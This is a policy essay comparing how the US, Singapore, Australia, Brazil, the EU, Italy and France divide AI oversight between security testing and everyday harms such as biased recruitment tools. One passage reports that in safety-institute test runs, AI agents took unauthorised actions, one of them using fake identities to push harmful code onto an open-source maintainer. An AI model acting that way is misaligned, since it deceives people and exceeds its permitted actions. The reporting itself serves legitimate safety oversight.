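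The department used a tool meant for exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a company by private letter that it now needs a licence to send a particular item abroad. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay from late June 2026, discusses the legal difficulties with using such a letter for a chatbot.

One difficulty is that the rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to every foreign national. People with no connection to military intelligence or to those countries therefore lost access too. Commerce also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

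A more basic difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has "exported" it to that person's country. But a release normally means handing over the technology itself, such as source code. Someone who uses Fable types a request and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The bureau had earlier treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

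The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The same rules leave out object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

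The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew it a week later. Earlier that month, Just Security had published a legal comment arguing that courts would immediately block any attempt to impose compulsory permits without plausible backing in statute. That may be right as law, but in practice the directive worked at once, and the models were offline for most of the month.

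It also seems to have influenced other companies. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The news site Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The centre is a progressive think tank that often criticises Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise describes the result as a de facto regime of involuntary preapproval.

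OpenAI's experience can fairly be called licensing, since the company waited for permission before a full release. But an ordinary licensing law would also give developers published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Here the government gained the power to delay a model without having to provide any of these. In late September it added another voluntary instrument, an accord in which six AI companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

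These measures strengthened only the security side. If the government found that a new model could break into a bank, it could press the developer to hold the model back. But neither the June order nor the export rules would help a user who found that the same model ranked women's CVs below men's.

### What is left to other federal agencies

The United States has no general federal data protection authority. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles consumer protection and some data protection, because it can act against businesses that treat people unfairly or deceive them, including about their data. The Labor Department enforces federal law on wages and safety at work, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) deals with discrimination by employers.

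*AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* (Sridhar, October 2024) called the FTC "incredibly proactive" on harms from AI. Its record under Trump is more mixed. In September 2025 the FTC demanded information from seven companies about companion chatbots and how the companies protect children who use them. Three months later it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could generate fake customer reviews, partly because, it said, the order burdened AI innovation. The FTC still has its powers, but the administration's AI policy now affects when it uses them.

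The change at the EEOC matters more for a case like the supermarket's. The tool put 20% of the men and 12% of the women above the line, so the women's rate was 60% of the men's. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a rate below 80% of the highest group's generally counts as evidence of "disparate impact", roughly what British law calls indirect discrimination. An American employer with these figures would have to show that its selection method was necessary for the job.

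In April 2025, however, Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. He argued that the doctrine pushes employers to consider race and sex to avoid lawsuits, when they should judge people on merit. That September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC had told staff in an internal memo to close pending complaints based on disparate impact alone.

Congress has not repealed the law behind these claims, so a rejected applicant could still sue the supermarket. But she knows only her own result. To show a pattern, she would need the scores of the other 999 applicants. EEOC investigators could have demanded those scores from the employer, but she would have to obtain them through a court case at her own expense. The EEOC's written remit does not show this gap, because the EEOC is still the responsible body.

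### The states

State governments can fill some of these gaps with their own consumer, privacy and discrimination laws, and several have passed laws about AI. But in an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump set up a task force to challenge the AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose AI laws he considers onerous, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*. He said the country needed a "minimally burdensome" national framework to keep its lead in AI.

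Rubin and colleagues expected the plan to face legal obstacles. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration must persuade a court or Congress to override it. But the threat alone may discourage states from passing new laws. Trump singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, one of the few American statutes written for systems like the recruitment tool.

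The order left much ordinary state law in place, and attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have turned to it. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

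The courts have yet to decide whether the allegations are true, but the suits show that state attorneys general take up this sort of harm in the United States. CAISSI's remit does not mention the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users. Attorneys general need no special AI law to argue that a company misled its customers, and in a lawsuit they can seek internal documents that CAISSI would see only if OpenAI agreed. They are also independent of the White House, and voters elect them in most states.

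The disadvantage of lawsuits is that they are slow. The attorneys general are suing over harm that they say has already happened, and cases of this size often take years, whereas the Commerce Department got two models withdrawn with one letter.

### Singapore

Singapore's government made an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. Digital Watch reports a $50 million grant for the centre from October 2022 and says its purpose is to fill gaps in the global science of AI safety. The centre's researchers work on testing models and checking whether AI-generated content is accurate.

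The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the public body that regulates and promotes the technology and media industries, helps fund the centre. IMDA also includes the Personal Data Protection Commission, which enforces the data protection law and can fine companies. So IMDA is involved in both testing and privacy enforcement, although it employs only the privacy officials, and the testers are university staff.

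Singapore's government created IMDA in 2016 because telecommunications, computing and media were merging. It placed the data protection commission there so that the public would trust companies that were using more and more personal data. The government did not design this arrangement for AI, but it suits AI fairly well. If researchers discover that a model repeats personal details from its training data, the officials who can investigate belong to the organisation that helps fund the research. In Britain, AISI's staff would have to take the same finding to a separate regulator.

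IMDA has also tried to test for everyday harms directly by developing AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit that companies can use to check their own systems for fairness and robustness, among other things. The software firm in the supermarket example could run it before selling the recruitment tool.

One weakness of the arrangement is that IMDA is supposed to help the technology industry grow, which may make it reluctant to embarrass a company. Another is that its data protection law does not apply to government agencies. Discrimination at work is still handled separately by the manpower ministry. In 2024 Digital Watch found too little public information to assess the centre's work, so the benefits of having one parent body are plausible but unproven.

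### Australia

Australia joined the international network of AI safety institutes in May 2024, before it had its own institute. The government announced one in November 2025 and described its remit a week later in the *National AI Plan*. The government planned to open the institute in early 2026, inside the industry department.

Australia's plan distinguishes "upstream" risks, which come from how developers build a model and what it can do, from "downstream" harms, which are the effects on people when someone uses it. This is close to the difference between model-level and use-level scrutiny, and the institute is to work on both. Its testers could examine a model's hacking ability as well as its treatment of job applicants, and no minister has excluded bias from their work. Japan's institute also had a wide remit when Digital Watch described it, including AI's social impact.

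The government said it needed its own technical expertise to keep up with AI and protect Australians from harm. It did not create an AI regulator or the binding "guardrails" it had proposed in 2024. It argued that most existing laws apply whatever technology a company uses, so existing regulators should stay responsible for AI in their own fields. The institute advises them and shares what it finds.

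Australia has therefore widened the remit without adding any powers. The institute can study a biased recruitment tool, but it must still persuade a regulator to act. Its budget is also limited. The government set aside A$29.9 million (roughly £15 million), while AISI has £66 million a year for a narrower range of subjects. With that budget, the institute's managers will have to choose how much time to spend on chatbots that harm lonely teenagers and how much on cyberattacks, and the remit alone does not set those priorities.

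India's plans in 2024 carried a different risk. Sridhar pointed out that the proposed institute would have no powers and that no Indian regulator was then taking enforcement action over AI. The data protection board was still only a proposal. If India's institute passed its findings to regulators, as Australia's does, there might be no regulator to act on them.

### Brazil

Brazil's Bill 2338 of 2023 would divide the regulation of AI among existing regulators in a national system coordinated by the data protection authority (ANPD). The central bank would still supervise AI in banking, and the health regulator would still supervise it in medical devices. The ANPD would set general rules and regulate AI directly in any sector that has no regulator of its own.

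Under that last duty, Brazil's ANPD would by default take on any harm that fits none of the existing remits, and it could impose fines. In Britain, no body is responsible for such a harm until a minister or regulator takes it up.

In 2023, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, argued for its own role in regulating AI. It said that AI systems depend heavily on personal data, that Brazilian data protection law already lets people request a review of decisions a computer has made about them, and that a separate AI regulator might interpret the same facts differently. The ANPD had an interest in this conclusion, but AI regulation and data protection do overlap, as the Italian cases against ChatGPT and DeepSeek show.

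The coordinating role would also stretch the ANPD. Its staff know how to judge whether a company has a lawful ground for using someone's data, but they would need different skills to judge whether a model can help design a weapon. The government did strengthen the authority in September 2025, when it made the ANPD a full regulatory agency and gave it a new law on protecting children online to enforce.

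Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, which must also approve it, had not voted on it by the end of 2025. Until the bill becomes law, the data protection authority (ANPD) can deal with AI only through the laws it already enforces.

The table sets the four arrangements side by side.

| Country | Who examines advanced models | Who deals with everyday harms | Who can compel a company | The government's reason |
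|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISSI, and the NSA for hacking ability | FTC, EEOC, Labor Department and the states | Commerce, on uncertain legal grounds; federal agencies and states under ordinary law | National security, and a lead in AI with little regulation |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, with funding from IMDA | IMDA for personal data; the manpower ministry for discrimination at work | The data protection commission within IMDA, for personal data | Gaps in safety science; for IMDA, merging industries and trust in the use of data |
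| Australia | AI Safety Institute | The same institute studies them; existing regulators enforce the law | Existing regulators | A need for technical expertise, and existing laws that already apply to AI |
| Brazil (planned) | No single testing body at the centre of the bill | Sector regulators, with the ANPD for the rest | The ANPD and sector regulators | The overlap between AI and personal data, as the ANPD argued |

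## How the EU AI Act shares out enforcement

The European Union (EU) wrote the division of AI enforcement into law in 2024 with the AI Act, as Brazil's bill would. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The Act covers both AI models and how organisations use them, so it deals with AI models that help people make weapons and with biased CV scores. Different bodies enforce the rules on models and the rules on uses, and the rules on bias start later.

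Under the Act, a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name is a "provider", and an organisation that uses the system is a "deployer". In the supermarket example, the software firm is the provider of the recruitment tool and the supermarket is the deployer. Annex III lists recruitment as a "high-risk" use, along with policing, border control, credit scoring and others. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems.

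### The AI Office and general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other firms can build products on it. Under Article 88, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the duties of companies that develop these models. It does this through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, not an independent agency.

The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91). If these are not enough to show whether the developer has complied, or if officials suspect a serious risk, they can evaluate the model themselves and require access to it, including its source code (Article 92). They can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

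AISI has none of these powers, but it often sees models before their release. The AI Office is in a weaker position at that stage because Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market (current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Developers of the most capable models still have to assess the risks before release, but the Office's power to restrict or recall a model is most useful afterwards.

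Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff that week. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The figures may not count the same kinds of job, but the AI Office, which unlike AISI can compel developers, seems to have far fewer people to test their models. The 2026 law added a requirement to give the AI Office adequate resources (Article 64(3)), but did not specify an amount.

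### Which risks developers must assess

Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks (Article 55). The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, which explains how developers can meet their duties. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must assess four risks for every such model:

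- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of the model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

This is close to AISI's list of subjects. The code also covers risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, but gives signatories more discretion over them. A developer that signs must consider whether its model could create such risks and whether they would be systemic. It has to assess them as fully as the four above only if it decides that they would be. In a draft of March 2025, the experts had made even considering these risks optional, and rights groups objected.

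A developer could often conclude in good faith that bias is not a systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Bias does not fit that definition well, because much weaker models are biased too. A developer that found its new model ranking women's CVs below men's could reasonably reply that its old model did the same.

The best defence of the code is that other parts of the Act deal with bias. An employer's recruitment tool is high-risk whatever model it runs on, and its provider will have to look for bias in the data when the duties on high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. This division is sensible because the effect on applicants depends so much on how the employer uses the tool. Until that date, however, neither part of the Act obliges anyone to test for this bias.

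The code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that does not sign must show another way that it meets its duties. The European Parliament and Council noted in the 2026 law that the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, even for developers that sign it.

The same law made it easier to test for bias voluntarily. To check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a developer may need data on people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. The new Article 4a lets model developers and the providers and deployers of AI systems use such data, under strict safeguards, when they cannot find bias any other way. It does not require developers of general-purpose models to look for bias.

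### National market surveillance authorities

National market surveillance authorities, a type of body the EU already used to check products such as toys and machinery, oversee most AI systems. Each country must have at least one for AI (Article 70). Financial regulators normally oversee the AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services (Article 74(6)).

Suppose the supermarket and the software firm were both in an EU country, and the high-risk duties already applied. A rejected applicant could complain to the market surveillance authority (Article 85). Its inspectors could demand the firm's technical documents and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code (Article 74). They could order the firm to correct the tool or take it off the market (Article 79). If the problem seemed to come from the underlying model and the inspectors could not get the information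 they needed, they could ask the AI Office, which would have 30 days to supply whatever it considered relevant (Article 75(3)).

In Britain, no public body has all of these powers over a recruitment tool. Neither the Information Commission nor the Equality and Human Rights Commission has the job of checking whether the product itself is fit for sale.

The Act's checks add to older laws rather than replace them. Data protection and consumer law still apply (Articles 2(7) and 2(9)), and countries can keep or pass laws that protect workers better (Article 2(11)). The supermarket could therefore satisfy the market surveillance authority and still face action from the data protection authority.

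For some uses, countries have less choice of authority. According to European Commission's *Article 74*, they must pick either a data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions, which include independence from government. The rule covers four areas of Annex III:

- biometric systems, such as face recognition, when the purpose is law enforcement, border management, or justice and democracy
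- other law enforcement uses
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and democratic processes

In most of these areas the government uses the AI, through its police and border guards, so an authority directed by ministers would be overseeing the government it answers to. Recruitment is not one of these areas, so a country can have an ordinary government agency oversee the supermarket's tool.

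### Documents and tests for equality bodies

Article 77 of the AI Act helps equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights to enforce their own laws. They do not enforce the Act itself unless their government also makes them a market surveillance authority. Each country decides which bodies qualify. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, a government web page, lists data protection, equal treatment, consumers, employees, children and elections among the fields that Austria includes.

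An equality body can obtain the documents that companies must keep under the Act if it needs them for its work. If the documents do not show whether a company broke the law on fundamental rights, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to test a high-risk system. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the equality body.

In the supermarket case, investigators could ask for the paired-CV test. Article 77 makes the test a legal duty, but the equality body has to know about the tool first. AISI's staff would have needed the developer's cooperation to run the test on a new model.

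The 2026 law changed how these bodies get documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, which prints the old and new wording side by side. Previously, an equality body could ask a company for documents directly, as long as it told the market surveillance authority. Now it must ask the authority, which gets them from the company if necessary. In return, it can ask about any AI system for which the authority holds or can obtain records, whereas the old right covered only the high-risk uses in Annex III.

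This will probably help a small equality body with no AI specialists, because the market surveillance authority knows what documents exist and can fine companies. But it makes the equality body depend on that authority's diligence. The law sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay", while a market surveillance authority that needs information about a model can expect it from the AI Office in 30 days. The equality body keeps any direct powers it has under other laws, so the effect will vary by country.

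### EU institutions and national security

The EU's own institutions also use AI. Their market surveillance authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) (Article 74(9)), which was already their data protection authority. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the EDPS can fine institutions that break the Act.

In March 2026, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, described his office's roles to members of the European Parliament (Wiewiórowski, 2026, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*). The office checks AI systems in use, certifies some biometric systems before use, enforces data protection law and must itself comply with the AI Act. It is also one of the bodies with rights under Article 77, so its data protection staff may need to ask its market surveillance staff for documents.

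To keep the roles apart, Wiewiórowski set up a separate AI unit and was considering new rules for how the two sides cooperate. His staff had also run a voluntary survey of the institutions' potentially high-risk systems. They found most of these systems in employment and in security, justice and borders, where the border agency Frontex and the police agency Europol work. The arrangement is a useful experiment in giving a data protection authority the wider job, but his office supervises public bodies rather than a large market of private companies.

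Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and does not affect governments' powers over national security. If an intelligence service has a system built to choose surveillance targets, neither the AI Office nor a market surveillance authority can inspect it under the Act. But because the exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for these purposes, if the police use the same system for ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use.

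Despite the exclusion, the AI Office can examine whether a commercial model could help someone build a weapon, because that risk comes from a product on the market. The code of practice lists it among the four risks that developers must always assess. The EU has in effect made weapons risk part of product regulation, whereas Britain and the United States leave it mostly to security officials. National governments can still run their own security tests alongside the Commission's.

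### What the 2026 law changed

The 2026 law gave more work to the AI Office and delayed much of the work of national authorities. Under the new Article 75(1), the Office alone supervises the provider of an AI system if that provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The original Act already gave the Office a role when one company made both the model and the system, but the new text widens that role and makes it exclusive.

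Lawmakers said this would make supervision more coherent. In the supermarket example, if an independent software firm builds the recruitment tool on someone else's model, the national authority supervises the firm. If the model's developer builds and sells the tool, the AI Office supervises the developer instead. In both cases, the national authority supervises the supermarket as the tool's user.

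A national authority that suspects a problem with a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate. The Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why (Article 75(2a)). It can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse (Articles 75a and 75c).

Exceptions cover critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, and some systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide themselves. On a plain reading, they do not include a policing or asylum tool that a commercial developer builds on its own model. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would supervise that developer, even though Article 74(8) otherwise puts such tools under an authority with guaranteed independence. The police force using the tool would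 still come under the independent national authority.

It is also unclear how equality bodies will get documents about systems that the AI Office supervises. Lawmakers wrote that the Office has the same responsibilities as a market surveillance authority, so it should presumably answer requests under Article 77. But under Article 75a(8), information that the Office collects with its new powers can be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, while an equality body would want it for a discrimination case. A company could well challenge such a handover in court.

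The delays affect everyday harms most. Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. A firm that started selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without meeting those duties. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

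Lawmakers moved faster on one everyday harm. From 2 December 2026, the 2026 law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with conditions for general tools that have adequate safeguards. The AI Office enforces the ban against a system's provider if the system comes from the developer of the underlying model or is part of a very large platform. The Office therefore has to deal with harms to individuals as well as with weapons and cyberattacks.

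| Body | What it supervises | Main articles | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Developers of general-purpose models | 88–94, 101 | Since August 2026 |
| AI Office | Systems that developers build on their own models, with exceptions, and AI in very large platforms | 75–75d | Since August 2026; duties for high-risk uses from December 2027 |
| National market surveillance authorities | Most other systems, and most organisations that use AI | 70, 74, 79 | Duties for high-risk uses from December 2027, for products from August 2028 |
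| Data protection authorities or equally independent bodies | Policing, borders, justice and elections | 74(8) | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Equality and other rights bodies | No systems under the Act itself, but they can obtain documents and request tests | 77 | Mostly once the high-risk duties apply |
| EDPS | EU institutions' use of AI | 74(9), 100 | High-risk duties from December 2027 |

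Data protection law may change too. The Commission proposed GDPR amendments in the same package as the 2026 law, but they were still under negotiation when that law took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Which authorities countries chose

The Act left each country to choose its market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. In *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, Pinto (2025) recorded what governments had done as of 23 July. She searched official websites, draft laws, press articles and legal blogs between February and July 2025, using machine translation where necessary.

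Most governments were late. Thirteen of the 27 had not announced their authorities, and 21 had not sent a law on the subject to parliament. Pinto analysed the plans of the other 14 countries. Two of these plans were not official, as a small opposition party had proposed the Bulgarian one and the German one predated an election. Her figures therefore describe plans more than working authorities.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommended in 2024 that countries choose those authorities for high-risk systems, citing their independence and experience. Pinto found that nine of the 14 countries gave their data protection authority a market surveillance role, while the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland did not. Each country had between one and 13 market surveillance authorities.

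A data protection authority with no role under the AI Act can still investigate an AI system's use of personal data. Wiewiórowski pointed out that this power covers systems that are not high-risk, which market surveillance authorities may have little reason to check. The authority can also use Article 77 if its government lists it as a fundamental rights body.

The choice of authority still matters because it affects who examines the whole system and what they look for. Germany preferred its telecommunications and energy regulator. According to Pinto, one reason given in the German draft law was that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights, which could hold back innovation. The German data protection authorities called the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". Both sides seem to have expected a data protection authority to be stricter, but they disagreed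 about whether that was good.

### Italy and France

Italy went furthest in treating AI supervision as a security matter. Law 132 of September 2025 made the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) the main market surveillance authority, with power to inspect and penalise companies. The Agency for Digital Italy, which promotes digital technology in government, became responsible for the bodies that certify AI systems. Financial regulators kept responsibility for their own sector. The law also preserves the existing powers of the data protection authority, the Garante.

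The Garante had asked for the job in 2024, when its president, Pasquale Stanzione, told parliament and the government that it had the independence and expertise the AI Act required. The ACN is a government agency, and the prime minister appoints its director. Critics objected that such an agency should not supervise AI that the government uses. In November 2024 the Commission commented on the draft law and reminded Italy that supervisors of AI in policing, migration and justice must be as independent as data protection authorities.

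The government defended its choice mainly on practical grounds. Both agencies already existed, had technical staff and could act quickly, and ministers considered AI a strategic matter that the government should steer. They could also point out that the Garante had lost no powers and could still open proceedings under data protection law, as it had over ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

The practical argument is a good one for some systems. ACN staff are well placed to judge whether someone could tamper with an AI system that controls a water supply. They have less experience relevant to judging whether a recruitment tool disadvantages women, though the agency could hire people with more. The argument that the government should steer AI is no reply to the critics, because they object to government control. Their case is strongest for police and border systems, where Article 74(8) requires independence,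 and much weaker for recruitment tools, to which that requirement does not apply.

Because the Garante keeps its powers, two authorities may examine the same tool. The ACN would check whether the recruitment tool met the AI Act's standards, and the Garante would check whether the supermarket used applicants' data lawfully. They could reach different conclusions, although EU courts expect authorities to cooperate when their laws overlap. An equality body that wanted the tool's documents under Article 77 would have to ask the ACN. Italy was also late in naming the fundamental rights bodies that can make such requests, and had still not done so in August 2025, nine months after the deadline, according to Pinto.

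France's plan gives its data protection authority, the CNIL, a central role. The government announced the plan after the main study's cut-off, but Pinto described it in October 2025. The CNIL would supervise 15 areas of AI use, so it could often check both a system and the personal data used in it. Pinto noted that the CNIL has a cooperative relationship with businesses, while its German counterparts have a reputation for caution, which may help explain why the two governments chose differently.

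The French plan is also complicated, with 17 market surveillance authorities, up to three of which may share a field. An Italian company that sells recruitment software knows that the ACN is its main supervisor under the Act. But a French company with several AI products, or someone who wants to complain about them, may have to work out which authority supervises each one.

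## The arguments for a narrow security remit, and the objections

Ministers in Britain, the United States and Italy have treated the testing or supervision of AI largely as a security matter. They gave brief reasons. Kyle, for example, cited national security and growth, and Lutnick complained of censorship. A better case for a narrow remit rests on focus, specialist skills, access to unreleased models, political survival and the powers that other authorities already have.

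A remit can be narrow in the subjects a body covers or in the powers the body has over companies. AISI's remit is narrow in both ways, but some of the arguments support only one kind of limit.

### Focus

The managers of an institute with several goals will tend to spend its limited staff time where results are easy to show, because ministers reward what they can see. Work with less visible results then suffers, even if everyone agrees that it matters. Ministers should therefore give different kinds of goals to different bodies.

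The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom explained the problem with a mathematical model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They began with a dispute about paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

In the model, a "principal", such as an employer or a minister, wants an "agent" to do several tasks but can measure only some of the results. Time spent on one task leaves less for the others, so the agent will do two tasks only if an extra hour brings the same reward in both. If the principal can measure only one of the two, any reward for that task draws all the agent's effort away from the other. A fixed wage can therefore work better than a bonus, even when the principal can measure one task perfectly.

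Suppose an institute's staff will work 10 days on whatever mix of tasks the minister asks for. They work extra days only for a reward, and x extra days reduce their well-being by x²/2 points. The minister can count the results of security tests but cannot measure progress on social harms. If staff spend c days on security and s days on social harms, the public gains 2√(c × s) points, so it gains nothing if either task gets no time.

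With a fixed budget, staff spend five days on each task and the public gains 2√25, or 10 points. If the minister then offers staff one point for each day's worth of security results, they gain by moving all their days to security and adding an eleventh. Beyond that, the extra effort would outweigh the reward. The public then gains nothing.

If the minister instead creates two bodies with five days each and rewards only the security body, its staff add a sixth day and the other body's staff still work five. The public gains 2√30, or about 10.95 points.

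| Arrangement | Days on security | Days on social harms | Public gain | Gain minus cost of extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body, fixed budget | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| One body, reward for security results | 11 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Two bodies, reward for the security body only | 6 | 5 | 10.95 | 10.45 |

Splitting the work beats a single body on a fixed budget by less than half a point. The damage in the second row comes from rewarding the institute only for its security results, so a minister who avoided doing that could keep both tasks in one body with little loss.

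Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this reasoning to American government agencies. Congress can't pay an agency a bonus, but it can change the agency's budget, widen its responsibilities or call its head to an unpleasant hearing. Biber predicted that agencies would neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even if officials share Congress's goals and no industry has undue influence over them. His main case is the US Forest Service, which some observers accuse of putting timber ahead of its other duties. Timber production is much easier to measure than the population of a rare, elusive species.

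Some statistical evidence also supports this. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) found that American federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, mainly, it seems, because their staff more often had to support people in one programme and restrain the same people in another. Carrigan's book on regulatory failures, which the Cato Institute reviewed, includes a Japanese agency that had to both promote and oversee nuclear power. Testing one model for two kinds of harm creates less conflict, because both tasks require the same scepticism towards the developer.

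The theory also implies a different boundary from the one Kyle drew. Bias is fairly easy to measure in some settings, as Coefficient Systems showed with its CV tests. Loss of control is harder to measure, because testers have to judge what a system might do in situations that have not yet arisen. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. On that basis, one body might run both hacking tests and CV tests while another works on loss of control. AISI currently handles both hacking and loss of control, so hacking tests could crowd out the work on loss of control.

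Some tasks also make each other easier, so rewarding one helps the other. For example, once AISI's staff have a new model running in their test software, putting a few thousand CVs through it should take little extra work.

The main objection to the focus argument is that when one body loses a goal, no other body may take it up. In the example, splitting helps only because the second body gets five days. If the minister removes social harms from the institute's remit and pays nobody else to work on them, the public gains nothing. Lee (2016), a law professor, warned that an agency that puts its core mission first will attend to problems selectively. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan likewise cautioned that separating conflicting missions can lead to neglected goals or poor coordination. A formal model in Carrigan's *Clarity or collaboration* (2017)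 shows that when tasks need coordination, one organisation can do better than two, despite confusion over priorities.

Supporters of the narrow remit can reply that AISI's staff did little about bias even when it was in the remit, so removing it only exposed an existing gap. That is probably true, but exposing the gap helps rejected job applicants only if ministers then give the work to another body.

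### Specialist skills and secrets

Testing whether AI can help with weapons or hacking requires experts who are hard for governments to hire and information that few people are allowed to see. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical staff into government for less than companies pay, and warn against overstretching them. If AISI took on more subjects, these staff would have less time for tests that few others can run, and more people might need access to sensitive material.

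The tests are demanding. In April 2026, AISI published an evaluation of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

Such tests can also go wrong. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, describes 122 AISI test runs in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the provider's cyber safeguards. One agent used made-up identities to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. Managers responsible for experiments like this have good reason not to want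 responsibility for many other subjects as well.

But most tests for bias don't require rare specialists or secret information. The CV tests cost little and needed no security clearance. If AISI hired a few statisticians and discrimination lawyers for this work, its virus experts could carry on as before. The new staff would compete for money and managers' time, but so would staff working on any other subject, including the survey on emotional support that AISI has already run.

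Secrecy is a better reason for caution before a model is released. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given government researchers non-public configurations of its systems and internal security information. It might not want a larger group to see these. But testers looking for bias could usually work with the version the developer plans to sell, without knowing how its defences against hackers work. So secrecy is a better argument for a separate, security-cleared team than for dropping other subjects.

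Keeping the specialists to one set of subjects can also leave them unaware of harms they should test for. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written with people from industry, academia and civil society, argued that information should flow in both directions. Developers of AI products need to know a model's limitations, and people who test models need to know what harms occur in use. A tester who had never heard that recruitment tools penalise career breaks would be unlikely to check for it.

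### Access to unreleased models

AISI depends on developers' cooperation, so its supporters also defend the narrow remit as a way to keep that cooperation. The argument has four steps:

1. AISI's staff cannot force a developer to share an unreleased model.
2. Developers share more readily with testers who cannot fine them or help others to do so.
3. Findings about privacy or discrimination could lead to fines or lawsuits, while findings about hacking ability are less likely to.
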